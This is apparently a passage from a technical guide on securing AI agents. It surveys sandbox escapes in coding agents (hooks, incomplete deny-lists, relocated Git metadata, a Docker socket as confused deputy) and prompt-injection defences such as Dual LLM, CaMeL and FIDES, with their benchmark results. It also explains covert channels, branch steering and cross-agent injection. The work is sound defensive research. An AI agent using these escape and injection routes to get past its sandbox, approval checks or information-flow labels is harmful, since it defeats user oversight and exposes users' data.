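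Another case involved hooks, which are commands that run automatically at a set moment, such as the end of an agent's turn. Cursor accepted hook settings in the format of a different product, Claude Code, and ran the commands without asking for the usual approval. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, attributes this to a habit of treating compatibility features as harmless and focusing security work on a product's own settings.

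The other two configuration cases also involved incomplete deny-lists, so the classes overlap. Antigravity blocked the agent from writing several sensitive editor files but missed one that can start a task when the user opens the project. Cursor blocked changes to Git's settings file at its usual location, but Git lets a project keep its metadata elsewhere. Cohen (2026), in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, concludes that the rule should have protected whatever Git would treat as its settings rather than a file name.

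A third class is the command trusted by name. Codex kept a list of commands that it ran without approval or a sandbox, assuming they could only display information. One Git command on the list has an option that writes its output to a file. An agent could use that option to change Git's settings so that a routine command would later run a program named there. The staff who first assessed the vulnerability report could not reproduce the problem because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel (2026) replied in *GitPwned* that the model's refusals vary from run to run, and that when it did comply, nothing else prevented the attack.

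The last class is the privileged local service. Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI avoided Antigravity's mistake by using sandbox profiles that deny by default. But each could let the agent contact Docker Desktop, which runs outside the sandbox and can reach the user's home directory. This makes Docker a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, points out that a sandbox profile limits what the agent's own process may request from the operating system, but not what another program does at the agent's request.

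| Product | Cause | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Sandbox profile that allowed operations by default | Google lowered the severity and reportedly issued no patch |
| Antigravity | Deny-list that missed a self-starting task file | Google lowered the severity and reportedly issued no patch |
| Cursor | Extension that ran Python interpreters from the project | Cursor fixed it in version 3.1.2 |
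| Cursor | Rule that covered only the usual location of Git's settings | Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Hook settings in another product's format | Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.0 |
| Codex | Git command trusted by name | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty |
| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Access to the local container service | Cursor fixed it in 3.0.0; OpenAI paid a bounty but called the report informational; the Gemini CLI team said its documentation covers the risk |

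Pillar benefits if buyers worry about these paths, so its account needs checking against other records. Entries in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) confirm three of the Cursor cases: the container problem (*CVE-2026-73218*, 2026), the Python problem (*CVE-2026-73217*, 2026) and the hooks problem (*CVE-2026-48124*). The container and Python entries, published three weeks after Pillar's reports, rate both flaws 7.7 out of 10. GitHub supplied the entries and the score, and the US standards agency NIST, which runs the database, had not yet made its own assessment. For Codex, the other record is OpenAI's note on a code change, copied in *Agent IDE*, a modified version of Codex. The note describes the same cause, and the change also removes automatic approval from several other Git commands, including some that delete branches or overwrite shared work.

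Four of the seven cases therefore have support from outside Pillar. Pillar is the only source for the fix for Git metadata in Cursor and for Google's reasoning on Antigravity, though The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* also reports that Google did not patch.

Some summaries overstate the repairs. Pillar's overview marks the container problem as fixed without distinguishing between the three products, and Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* also calls it resolved. According to Lisichkin's detailed account, only Cursor changed its product. The Next Web counts three vendors that patched, which would have to include Google, because only three vendors make the four products.

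OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended, but defended its answer by saying that Codex denies access to local services unless the active profile explicitly allows it, so most sessions are not exposed. Lisichkin's demonstration did need network access turned on. The two positions are compatible, and together they show that an inventory is valid for only one configuration, so the designer has to repeat it for each setting a user can change. The Gemini CLI team's answer is weaker, because a warning in the documentation leaves the path open for everyone who has not read it.

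Google considered the Antigravity cases hard to exploit because an attacker has to trick the user or get them to trust a hostile project. The task file attack also works only after the user reopens the project. These conditions lower the risk for a developer who works only on their own code, but they offer little protection to someone who uses an agent to examine unfamiliar projects, which is a common reason to want a sandbox.

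Lisichkin (2026) argues in *A time bomb in .vscode* that better lists of files cannot close this gap. A list of permitted files is safer than a list of prohibited ones, but it is harder to maintain and still controls only the writer. He proposes that the editor stop running settings that an agent wrote. That is a conversion in the sense used here, and it requires the editor to record who wrote each file, which ordinary file systems do not do reliably when an agent works under the user's account.

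### Readers that run no files

Pillar's cases mostly end with a program running a file or a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* covers a wider range in its table of eleven attacks, which marks the security principles each one violated. Besides failures of information flow and mediation, the table records excessive privilege in six attacks, tampering with the trusted computing base in two, and a failure to allow for human error in two. These counts are approximate because the paper's text describes violations that the table omits. For example, the text describes an attack on Cursor as a failure of mediation and tamper resistance, but the table marks neither.

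In the attack on ChatGPT's memory, the privileged reader was the same app in later conversations, where it treated the attacker's stored text as the user's own preference. The user's words then leaked through a second path, in the address the app requested when it displayed an invisible image from the attacker's server. Blocking unknown image addresses would have stopped this leak, but the false preference would have stayed in memory and could have caused leaks through any other exit, so the designer has to address both paths.

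The leak from Claude Code shows why name lookups need their own row. The lookup was a side effect of a permitted command, but a server on the internet read it. A lookup normally happens before any connection, so blocking connections to unknown servers may not help, and the mediator has to control the lookup itself.

Displays are also readers. One of the eleven attacks used command-line tools that printed a model's output directly to a terminal, the text window in which developers type commands. Terminals treat certain character sequences as commands, so text that looked like an answer could, for example, change the clipboard. In DeepSeek's web service, the user's browser ran a script that the model had decoded from an uploaded file, and the script stole the token that kept the user logged in. A person can also be the reader. Microsoft's Copilot produced a link with private data hidden in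 it, and the user sent the data out by clicking the link.

The sandbox and the mediator belong on the list too, because they take input. Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, could edit its own settings file, including the list of commands it could run without asking. Lutra Security's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026) describes a similar flaw. Cursor's sandbox let each command write to its working directory, but the agent could choose that directory and so extend the area it was allowed to change. According to Fogel, Codex had an earlier flaw with the same cause. In all three products, the agent could supply part of the policy meant to restrict it.

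### Covert channels

Some paths are easy to leave off the list because nobody built them to carry messages. Butler Lampson described such paths in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which is about preventing a program from passing a customer's private data to the program's owner. Lampson distinguished three kinds of leak. A storage channel is anything one program writes and another reads, such as a file. A legitimate channel has a proper purpose but can carry extra information, as when a program hides data in the bill for its work. A covert channel is not meant to transfer information at all.

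One of his examples uses a file that only one program can open at a time. The sender holds the file open to signal a 1 and closes it to signal a 0, while the receiver repeatedly tries to open it. Neither program needs to read or write the file's contents. A program can also send a signal by varying how heavily it uses the processor, which another program can detect by measuring how much its own work slows down.

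Such a channel exists wherever one program can affect a shared resource and another can observe the effect. To remove it, neither program's behaviour can be allowed to affect what the other can observe. Each would need a fixed share of the processor, memory and disk, and could not use what the other leaves idle. Few operators accept that waste, and it is easy to miss a shared component. Separate machines remove most of the sharing, but if they communicate through a mediator, message timing can still carry a signal.

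Random delays slow a covert channel without stopping it. If the sender signals by making an operation take slightly longer, and the operator adds random noise to every measurement, the receiver can average *n* repetitions to reduce independent noise by a factor of √*n*. With ten times as much noise, the sender must repeat each bit about a hundred times, which makes the channel about a hundred times slower but never reduces its capacity to zero. Lampson suggested limiting the capacity as a less demanding alternative for customers who could accept some leakage.

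How much leakage is acceptable depends on the secret. The US Department of Defense's 1985 *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* called leakage rates above 100 bits per second high and rates below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. But at 1 bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in a little over four minutes. An agent that runs overnight has time to leak many keys, so it is safer to keep such keys out of its reach. A mediator can also answer at fixed intervals so that its delays reveal nothing about the privileged side, though this makes the service slower.

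A covert channel works only if something at the other end observes it. The privileged agent that receives a file name and a line number does not measure delays, so a quarantined agent could hardly steer it through timing. Covert channels mainly threaten secrecy and the separation between agents that might look for each other's signals. Even there, information usually escapes by simpler routes first. The package service that OpenAI's agents used as a message board was an ordinary storage channel, and the leaking name lookup was a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense. A designer with limited time should deal with shared files and services before measuring processor load.

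### Signs of an incomplete list

Nobody can prove that an inventory of a large system is complete, but past failures show where to look for gaps. One sign of a gap is that the inventory lists items by name rather than by function. In February 2026, Cursor fixed a flaw that let an agent write to Git's settings and hooks, as recorded in MITRE's public catalogue of security flaws (*CVE-2026-26268*, 2026). The later case with relocated metadata involved the same reader and the same kind of settings. An entry for "anything Git will load as configuration for this project" would have covered both.

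Repeated flaws around one reader suggest that each repair covered only the reported example. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026) describes a repeated flaw in Codex, seven months after OpenAI had tightened its checks on Git commands. The safety check and PowerShell, a command language, interpreted the same marker differently, so Codex could again run a file-writing Git command without asking the user. When a checker and a reader interpret the same text separately, the inventory needs to record what the reader will do with it.

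An inventory may also list commands and tools but omit the environment variables and arguments that affect what they do. Docker, which sells its own sandbox, describes a Cursor flaw that let an agent silently change environment variables. The developer then saw and approved an accurate request for a harmless command, and the attacker's code ran. SecurityWeek traces an earlier flaw in Antigravity, which Google patched in late February 2026, to a file-search tool that did not sanitize one of its parameters, so an attacker could put commands in it.

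A list is also suspect if every reader on it acts immediately. Hooks run at the end of a turn, editor tasks run when a project opens, and memories load in a later session. A test that stops when the agent stops will miss all of these. Features bundled with a product, or included for compatibility with another, deserve a separate search because the people who wrote the security rules may not have known about them.

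The designer can also compare the list with what happens on a running machine. To confirm the Python case, Lisichkin substituted an interpreter that recorded which program had started it, which was the editor's extension process. A defender can similarly use the operating system's audit logs to find every process outside the sandbox that opens or runs a file the agent wrote. Any such process missing from the list is an overlooked path. The test should include restarting the editor, reopening the project and starting a new session. It also needs separate logs for calls to local services and for name lookups, since those paths may leave no file behind.

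## Passing values the privileged agent never reads

The agent that reads material from strangers has something the privileged side needs, so one path between them has to stay open. The strictest option that still gets work done is to pass a value across without the privileged agent reading it. The privileged agent handles only a name for the value, so text in the value can't give it instructions. A conventional program substitutes the real value when a tool needs it.

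### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed this arrangement for personal assistants that read e-mail and act on it. A privileged agent takes requests from the user and can call tools. A quarantined agent processes untrusted text and has no tools, and Willison assumes it could turn against the user at any moment. The controller between them is ordinary software, not a language model. It runs the tools, calls both models and stores their results. When the quarantined agent produces text, the controller saves it under a name such as VAR1 and tells the privileged agent only that VAR1 exists. The name is an opaque reference, which lets the privileged agent pass the text on without reading it.

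Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and adds that Bob's e-mail address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes.

| Step | What the privileged agent sees | What the quarantined agent sees | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the notes | The user's request | Nothing | Fetches the notes and stores them as NOTES |
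| Extract the document's name | The request and the name NOTES | The text of the notes and a question about the document | Stores the answer as TITLE |
| Extract Bob's address | The request and the names NOTES and TITLE | The text of the notes and a question about the address | Stores the answer as ADDRESS |
| Fetch the document | The request and three names | Nothing | Looks up the file that TITLE refers to and stores it as DOC |
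| Send it | The request and four names | Nothing | Replaces DOC and ADDRESS with their contents and sends the e-mail |

If somebody has edited the notes to include an instruction to delete the user's mail, the five steps stay the same, because only the quarantined agent reads the instruction, and that agent can't delete anything.

But an instruction in the notes can also make the quarantined agent return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The controller stores it as ADDRESS, every step runs as planned, and the document goes to the attacker. This makes the privileged agent a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that researchers at Google DeepMind used this request to show the weakness.

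Willison had called his own proposal "pretty bad" for other reasons. It is complicated to build, and its protection fails if a single feature lets untrusted text reach the privileged agent. It also assumes that everything the user types is trustworthy, which was false in Anthropic's phishing exercise. The controller has to show results to the user, so a hostile e-mail can still produce a summary with a request to paste private data into an outside website. It also has to restrict links and images in that text to approved addresses.

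### A plan written before anything is read

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, keeps the two agents and adds a check on the values that pass between tools. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The privileged agent writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request, before any tool runs. Simplified, a plan for the request about Bob looks like this:

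```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's e-mail address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program, makes the tool calls and keeps a record with every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the record's two parts. Sources lists where the value came from, and Readers lists who may read it. The interpreter tracks which values the program computed from which others, so it can trace the address to the notes. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their records. The function allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

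A policy for sending e-mail might require that the recipient's address come from the user or from a list of known contacts. An address that appears only in the notes fails this test, and the interpreter can ask the user to approve it. Another policy might require that the recipient already have permission to read the document. That would block the attacker's address, but it would also block Bob's if nobody had yet given him access.

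The record of origin can't distinguish Bob's real address from the attacker's, since both would come from the same notes. CaMeL therefore asks the user before sending, and the user has to notice that the address is wrong. This is better than a silent theft, but its value depends on how rarely the system asks. The DeepMind paper warns of user fatigue and of the work of writing and maintaining policies. Willison, who has two decades of experience with application security, says he still finds such policies hard to think through.

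Values that the plan sets in advance stay fixed. *The LLMbda Calculus*, a 2026 paper that models agents in a small formal language, includes a CaMeL-style plan in which the quarantined agent extracts a recipient's address from an e-mail. An injected prompt in that e-mail could not change the outgoing message's subject or body, because the plan had already set both. The address stayed marked as untrusted when the program passed it along.

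The division can also improve privacy. The privileged agent has to be a capable model because it writes the program, but extracting an address is easier, so a smaller model on the user's own computer could do it. The company that hosts the larger model would then never receive the contents of the notes.

CaMeL checks its policies against one call at a time, which makes some sensible rules hard to express. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's agent that must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. The agent breaks this rule by leaving out a call, so no individual call violates it. Checking each call only when it is reached can also waste work. If isolating a computer from the network needs approval and the plan has no step to get it, CaMeL detects the problem only after running all the earlier steps.

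Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before anything runs. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, a map of the points the program can reach and the moves between them, and tests rules over every path through it. One such rule is

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)),

which means that at every point on every path, if the plan sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may derive from untrusted data. If a path breaks a rule, the software describes that path to the privileged agent, which can then repair the plan. The map is only approximate for loops, since it allows them to run any number of times, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file, stay with CaMeL's checks at run time.

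### CaMeL on AgentDojo

Most measurements of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes its 97 user tasks, such as making a reservation or paying a bill, in four simulated settings (an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack). For the attacked runs, the benchmark hides an instruction in data that the agent will read during a user task. Small programs then check whether the agent achieved the user's goal and whether it achieved the attacker's. The results give utility, the share of legitimate tasks completed, and the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

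The DeepMind paper claims that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. An outside test supports this for security, but CaMeL failed most of the tasks. *SecureClaw*, a 2026 paper that proposes a competing defence, ran CaMeL's released code through an adapter and recorded no successful attack in 629 attacked runs. CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without an attack, and it completed the user's task in 195 of the attacked runs. SecureClaw, which lets the agent choose its steps one at a time, completed 59 tasks without an attack and 356 under attack. A competitor's adapted version may understate CaMeL's performance, but supporters of the approach also report a loss. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that defences of this type reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent.

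CaMeL also took much longer than simple filters in tests for *ToolFence*, another defence from 2026. For each task, the model may have to write a program, rewrite it after errors and make extra calls to the quarantined agent.

Zero successes in 629 runs would put the true rate below about 0.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence only if the runs were independent samples of what attackers do, and they are not. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, point out that AgentDojo uses a fixed set of hand-written attacks, so a filter can score well by recognizing their wording. This criticism affects CaMeL less, because CaMeL doesn't depend on recognizing attacks. For CaMeL, the benchmark's weakness is the kind of attack it tests. According to Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, evaluations of defences have concentrated on attacks that add an action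 the user never wanted. A plan written in advance rules those out by construction, so a zero score on them is little evidence about attacks that only change a value inside an approved action.

### FIDES and information-flow labels

FIDES, an agent design from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps similar records as labels. It differs from CaMeL mainly in when it plans. CaMeL's privileged agent writes a complete program at the start, while the one in FIDES chooses each step after learning that the previous one has finished. FIDES therefore has to track what the agent has read so far as well as where each value came from.

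Every piece of data has an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a secrecy label. In the simplest scheme the secrecy label is public (L) or secret (H). When software or a model computes something from several inputs, the result takes the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the most restrictive combination:

T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H.

A secrecy label can instead be the set of people who may read the data, with the intersection of the sets as the join. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. An integrity label can similarly be the set of people who may have written the data. The join is then the union, because anyone who could change an input could influence the result.

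Costa and colleagues use two rules to decide whether an action may proceed. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may proceed only if the decision to call the tool and all of the tool's arguments are labelled trusted. An action that sends data out may proceed only if every recipient is allowed to read the data. Under this second rule, an injected instruction can still cause a message to be sent, but only to people allowed to read its contents.

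A designer can also loosen the integrity rule for individual arguments. For a chat message, FIDES can require that the decision to send and the recipient be trusted but accept untrusted text in the body, so that users can still forward web search results.

Joins are a problem because they can only make a label more restrictive. For example, an agent might track labels but have no opaque references. Its user asks it to find a proposed date in three recent e-mails, compare it with her calendar, and message her manager, whose address she types into the request.

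| Item | Its own origin | Label the agent gives it |
|---|---|---|
| The request, with the manager's address | The user | Trusted |
| The three e-mails | Strangers | Untrusted |
| The calendar entries | The user | Untrusted, because the agent chose to look them up after reading the e-mails |
| The manager's address in the outgoing message | The user | Untrusted, because the model wrote it out again after reading the e-mails |
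| The text of the message | The e-mails and the calendar | Untrusted |
| A new calendar entry for the meeting | The agent | Untrusted, and still untrusted when a later session reads it |

Everything after the second row is labelled untrusted, including an address the user typed herself, so the integrity rule blocks the message even though nobody has attacked anything. The label is reasonable, since a model that has read a hostile e-mail could write a different address, but it is very cautious because no one can tell which parts of its input a model used.

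Opaque references prevent most of this growth. FIDES compares the label of each new result with that of the agent's working context. If the result is more restrictive, FIDES stores it under a name and shows the agent only the name. In the example, the e-mails stay hidden, so the context, the calendar entries and the manager's address all remain trusted. A quarantined model extracts the date and drafts the text. Only the body of the message is untrusted, and a rule allows untrusted text there, so the message goes through.

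Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo to measure the effect with OpenAI's GPT-4o and averaged five runs. The figures are the percentage of tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with labels and checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
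| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Label growth caused the collapse in the third column. Travel is an exception because many of its tools may run after the agent has read untrusted data, as long as nothing secret leaks. FIDES failed some travel tasks because GPT-4o confused the names of the references. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with the same checks rose from 8 to 16 percentage points.

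In the attacked runs, the ordinary agent without checks carried out the attacker's goal 152 times. FIDES without its checks did so 21 times, because the agent could still open a hidden value and act on it, and with the checks it never did. These counts come from a manual review. AgentDojo recorded three successes against the full system, but the researchers excluded cases where the rules had blocked the action, where the rules permitted it, or where the attack changed only some text. Excluding blocked actions corrects a scoring error. Under the other two exclusions, an attack succeeds only if it breaks the rules, so an attack that harms the user without breaking them isn't counted.

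The labels also relied on knowing the attacks in advance, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company that installs such a system has no list of future attacks and has to decide field by field whom it trusts. Marking too few fields as untrusted lets an attack in through a trusted field, while marking too many prevents the agent from completing some tasks.

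A trusted label doesn't make a decision sensible either. In one banking task, the agent is supposed to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction's description, which a stranger could have written, but showed the date and amount. GPT-4o judged the transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without looking at the description. The benchmark counted this as a success, and the password change broke no rule.

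Labels on data can also miss information that leaks through the choice of steps. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, a formal study from 2026, gives a minimal example. A plan has the quarantined agent answer a yes-or-no question, then sends the number 1 for yes or 0 for no. Both numbers are constants from the trusted plan, so neither has a restrictive label, yet whoever receives the number learns the answer. Costa and colleagues accept this gap in FIDES. To close it completely, they would have to forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent reads something secret.

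Kolluri and colleagues, from the same group at Microsoft, object to how such systems are usually scored. Published tests compare a defended agent that gets no human help with an undefended one that may do anything without asking. In real products, the undefended agent would have to stop for approval before most consequential actions. The researchers therefore count how many approvals each design needs for the tasks it completes. Even basic label tracking cut that number by a factor of up to 1.5 on AgentDojo with no loss of completed tasks. Prudentia, an agent that also takes the rules into account when planning, needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals and completed up to 9 per cent more tasks than FIDES when no approvals were available. The objection is fair for products that do ask their users, but there are still tasks that a secure design can't complete at all.

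### What untrusted data can affect under six patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes the Dual LLM pattern among six designs. All six follow the principle that an agent that has read untrusted input must be unable to take a harmful action because of it. They differ in how much influence the input still has.

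| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted data can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results | The results shown to the user, but no choice of action |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before reading anything | The contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | How the system treats that one document |
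| Dual LLM | The privileged agent handles results by reference | The values behind the references |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The values, and which of the program's existing branches runs |
| Context minimization | The software deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query | The query, but not the wording of the later reply |

Unlike the others, the last pattern treats the user's own prompt as possibly hostile. A customer might ask a sales assistant for a quotation and slip in an instruction to grant a large discount. If the software deletes the prompt before the model writes its answer, the model no longer has that instruction to follow.

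The action selector is stricter than opaque references but often too strict to be useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that has to find all the tax documents on a computer. If it can only choose from a fixed list of commands, it is immune to instructions in the files, but it can't judge which files are tax documents, and that judgment was the reason for using a language model.

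A plan fixed in advance restores that ability but brings back some of the risk. Suppose the plan allows only two commands, one to search for files and one to move them. Both look harmless, but an instruction hidden in a file could still lead the assistant to find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive. A fixed list of tools gives little protection if the tools are broad and their arguments are unrestricted.

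Map-reduce restricts an attacker more when the task can be divided. To collect a month's invoices, for example, the software gives each file to a separate model, which outputs only whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can write a file that tricks the model into including it, but they could have done the same with a fake invoice, and the file can't affect the results for other files.

### Hostile values in approved actions

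Foerster and colleagues distinguish control-flow integrity from data-flow security. Control-flow integrity means that the planner alone determines which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means that untrusted data can't manipulate the tools' arguments or the answers that the conditions depend on. The Dual LLM pattern provides only control-flow integrity. CaMeL and FIDES add policies for the arguments, but a policy has to allow untrusted content wherever the task requires it.

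For example, if the user asks for a summary of her latest e-mails, one of them can instruct the quarantined agent to return an empty summary, and no label or rule will prevent it. A reply to an outsider is more dangerous because it can leak private information. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that drafts a reply from the user's recent e-mails. The quarantined agent has to read private messages to write the draft, and the outsider's e-mail can instruct it to hide some of their contents in the text. The privileged agent never sees the draft, and the recipient and action are the ones the user requested. A rule restricting who may read the contents of each message would catch this if the private messages were labelled accurately. It would also block many legitimate replies, since replies often tell the recipient something they did not know.

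A value that one agent treats as data can also become an instruction when it is passed to another agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL. One queried a database, one sent notifications, and an orchestrator gave both their instructions. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address. The orchestrator and the database agent both treated this instruction as data, and it did not change their plans. The orchestrator then inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent regarded the orchestrator as its user, so its privileged model treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that e-mailed the data to the attacker.

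The researchers ran CaMeL without policies, but a policy on recipients might not have helped, because the attacker's address had arrived in what looked like the user's own words and the record of where it came from was gone.

The repair gives each message between agents two channels. One contains instructions that the sending agent's privileged model wrote, and the other contains references to untrusted values, which the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. On a version of AgentDojo extended to several agents, the attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0 per cent with the two channels. The attack built to cross a boundary in this way worked, so the 0.2 per cent figure probably means that the benchmark's attacks seldom do. The repair reduces utility somewhat, though less with stronger models. In the inventory of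 paths, another agent's instruction field therefore counts as a privileged reader, even if that agent is very well protected against its own tools.

### Steps that depend on what the material says

Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if nobody can plan the necessary actions until someone reads the data, as when a user asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do list. By their count, such tasks make up 5 per cent of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10 per cent of its travel tasks, but more than 40 per cent of its banking and Slack tasks. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed far more often when the user names no action and tells the agent to do whatever the content says. They also note that people usually leave some of the details to the agent, since that is why they delegate.

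FIDES offers three ways to handle these tasks. The privileged agent can open the hidden value, but this makes its context untrusted, so later consequential actions fail the integrity rule. In Kolluri and colleagues' version, the user can endorse the value, which keeps the context trusted. Or the quarantined agent can answer a question in a form too small to hold an instruction, such as yes or no. For example, the privileged agent needs only a yes or no to find out whether any of three e-mails proposes a meeting. If the answer is yes, the quarantined agent extracts the details into a reference, and the privileged agent passes them to the calendar without reading them.

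CaMeL has to write every possible branch into the program beforehand. This is manageable when tools return tidy records, but much harder when an agent operates a computer through the screen, because a cookie notice or login page may appear at any time. Foerster and colleagues applied the design to such agents. Their privileged model writes a plan full of conditions without seeing the screen, a quarantined model checks the screen to determine whether each condition holds, and the interpreter chooses the branch. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan was fallback steps that never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept at most 57 per cent of the performance that leading models achieve when they can see the screen.

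Every branch is also a choice that an attacker can influence. Someone who controls part of a web page can make a condition appear true and send the agent down a branch that the plan permits but the user wouldn't want. The page doesn't need to contain any instructions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and Shumailov, 2026) tested this on 101 tasks. The attacks succeeded in 94.4 per cent of runs with standard agents and 89.5 per cent of runs with a plain Dual LLM design, so hiding the page from the planner gave almost no protection.

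CaMeL's policies are difficult to apply here, because the same click may close a notice or delete an account. In a browser, ceLLMate can check web requests instead, but Foerster and colleagues point out that desktop programs have no equivalent layer. Zingrillo and colleagues propose attaching limits to each branch when the planner writes it, including limits on the destinations it may reach. A false condition can still select the wrong branch, but that branch can do only what its limits allow.

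The agent that repairs bugs from public reports has the same problem in a milder form. It could pass a file name unread to a tool that opens the file. But a missing password check and a memory error need different repairs, so the privileged agent has to know which type of bug it is looking for. Jacob and colleagues therefore let it read the bug type, but restricted the values that the type could take.

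## Limiting what a message can say

When the privileged agent has to learn something from untrusted material, as in bug repair, the designer must choose the form that information takes. Researchers have tested a strict form of numbers and fixed choices, and a looser one that allows a line or two of ordinary English.

### Numbers and fixed choices

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) call the strict form type-directed privilege separation in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, the first version of their paper on the bug-repair agent. A message from the quarantined agent may contain only integers, decimals, true-or-false values, and choices from a list of strings that the developer wrote in advance, or a combination of these. The quarantined agent can't send free text, although it can store it behind an opaque reference. They argue that an instruction needs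 free text, which none of the permitted types can hold.

Software can enforce such a format while the model is still writing. A language model produces one token at a time by choosing from a list of candidates, and constrained decoding removes every candidate that would break the format. A model restricted to yes or no can't give a third answer, whatever a hostile document tells it. Costa and colleagues use this method in FIDES, and they add the type of each answer to its label. They order the types by how much information each can carry:

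bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string.

A Boolean (bool) is a true-or-false value, an enumeration (enum) is a choice from a fixed list, and a string is free text of any length. Because an untrusted Boolean gives its source only one bit of influence, a rule can allow a consequential action to depend on it while still rejecting an untrusted string. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that the published tests of FIDES left this exception switched off, so they don't measure how many more tasks it would allow. It also warns that nobody can tell from a single run whether a value accepted under the exception was the harmless answer the designer intended or a leak.

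In *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep working across many requests, the planning model writes a separate format for each question it gives the quarantined model. The quarantined model is instructed to return an explicit failure value, if the format has one, when it can't answer from the material supplied. Every format should include such a value, because a model that can only answer with a number from 1 to 5 will return one even if the document doesn't cover the subject, and the privileged agent can't distinguish that number from a real answer.

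A fixed format alone does not keep instructions out of a message. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to remove free-text channels between the parts of an agent by using enumerations, fixed schemas (descriptions of the fields a message must have) and required field names. Enumerations remove these channels, but a schema with one unrestricted string field still lets a message carry any sentence. The mediator therefore has to check each field's type as well as its name.

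### Three systems before and after

Jacob and colleagues built three agents with and without this restriction. The first searches an online shop for an item a user has described and buys it. The pages it visits contain customer reviews, which anyone can write. In the tests, a malicious reviewer tries to reduce a competitor's sales by ending a review of the right product with an instruction to leave the page. In the defended design, a quarantined agent reads each review and returns two integers, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged agent decides based on the median of each score and the number of reviews.

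Using the median limits how much one hostile review can change a product's score. Suppose nine reviews have support scores of 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 and 10. If an attacker turns one of the 9s into a 0, the mean falls from 8.3 to 7.3, but the median stays at 8. This works only if most of the reviews are honest. A product with only one review has no protection, so the privileged agent also receives the number of reviews.

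The shopping tests used WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products. WebShop has no reviews of its own, so the researchers generated some with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The benchmark scores a purchase by whether the item has the requested features and price, so an agent could do well without learning anything from the reviews. The restriction does no harm on this benchmark, but the result can't show that two integers preserve what a shopper would want to know from a review.

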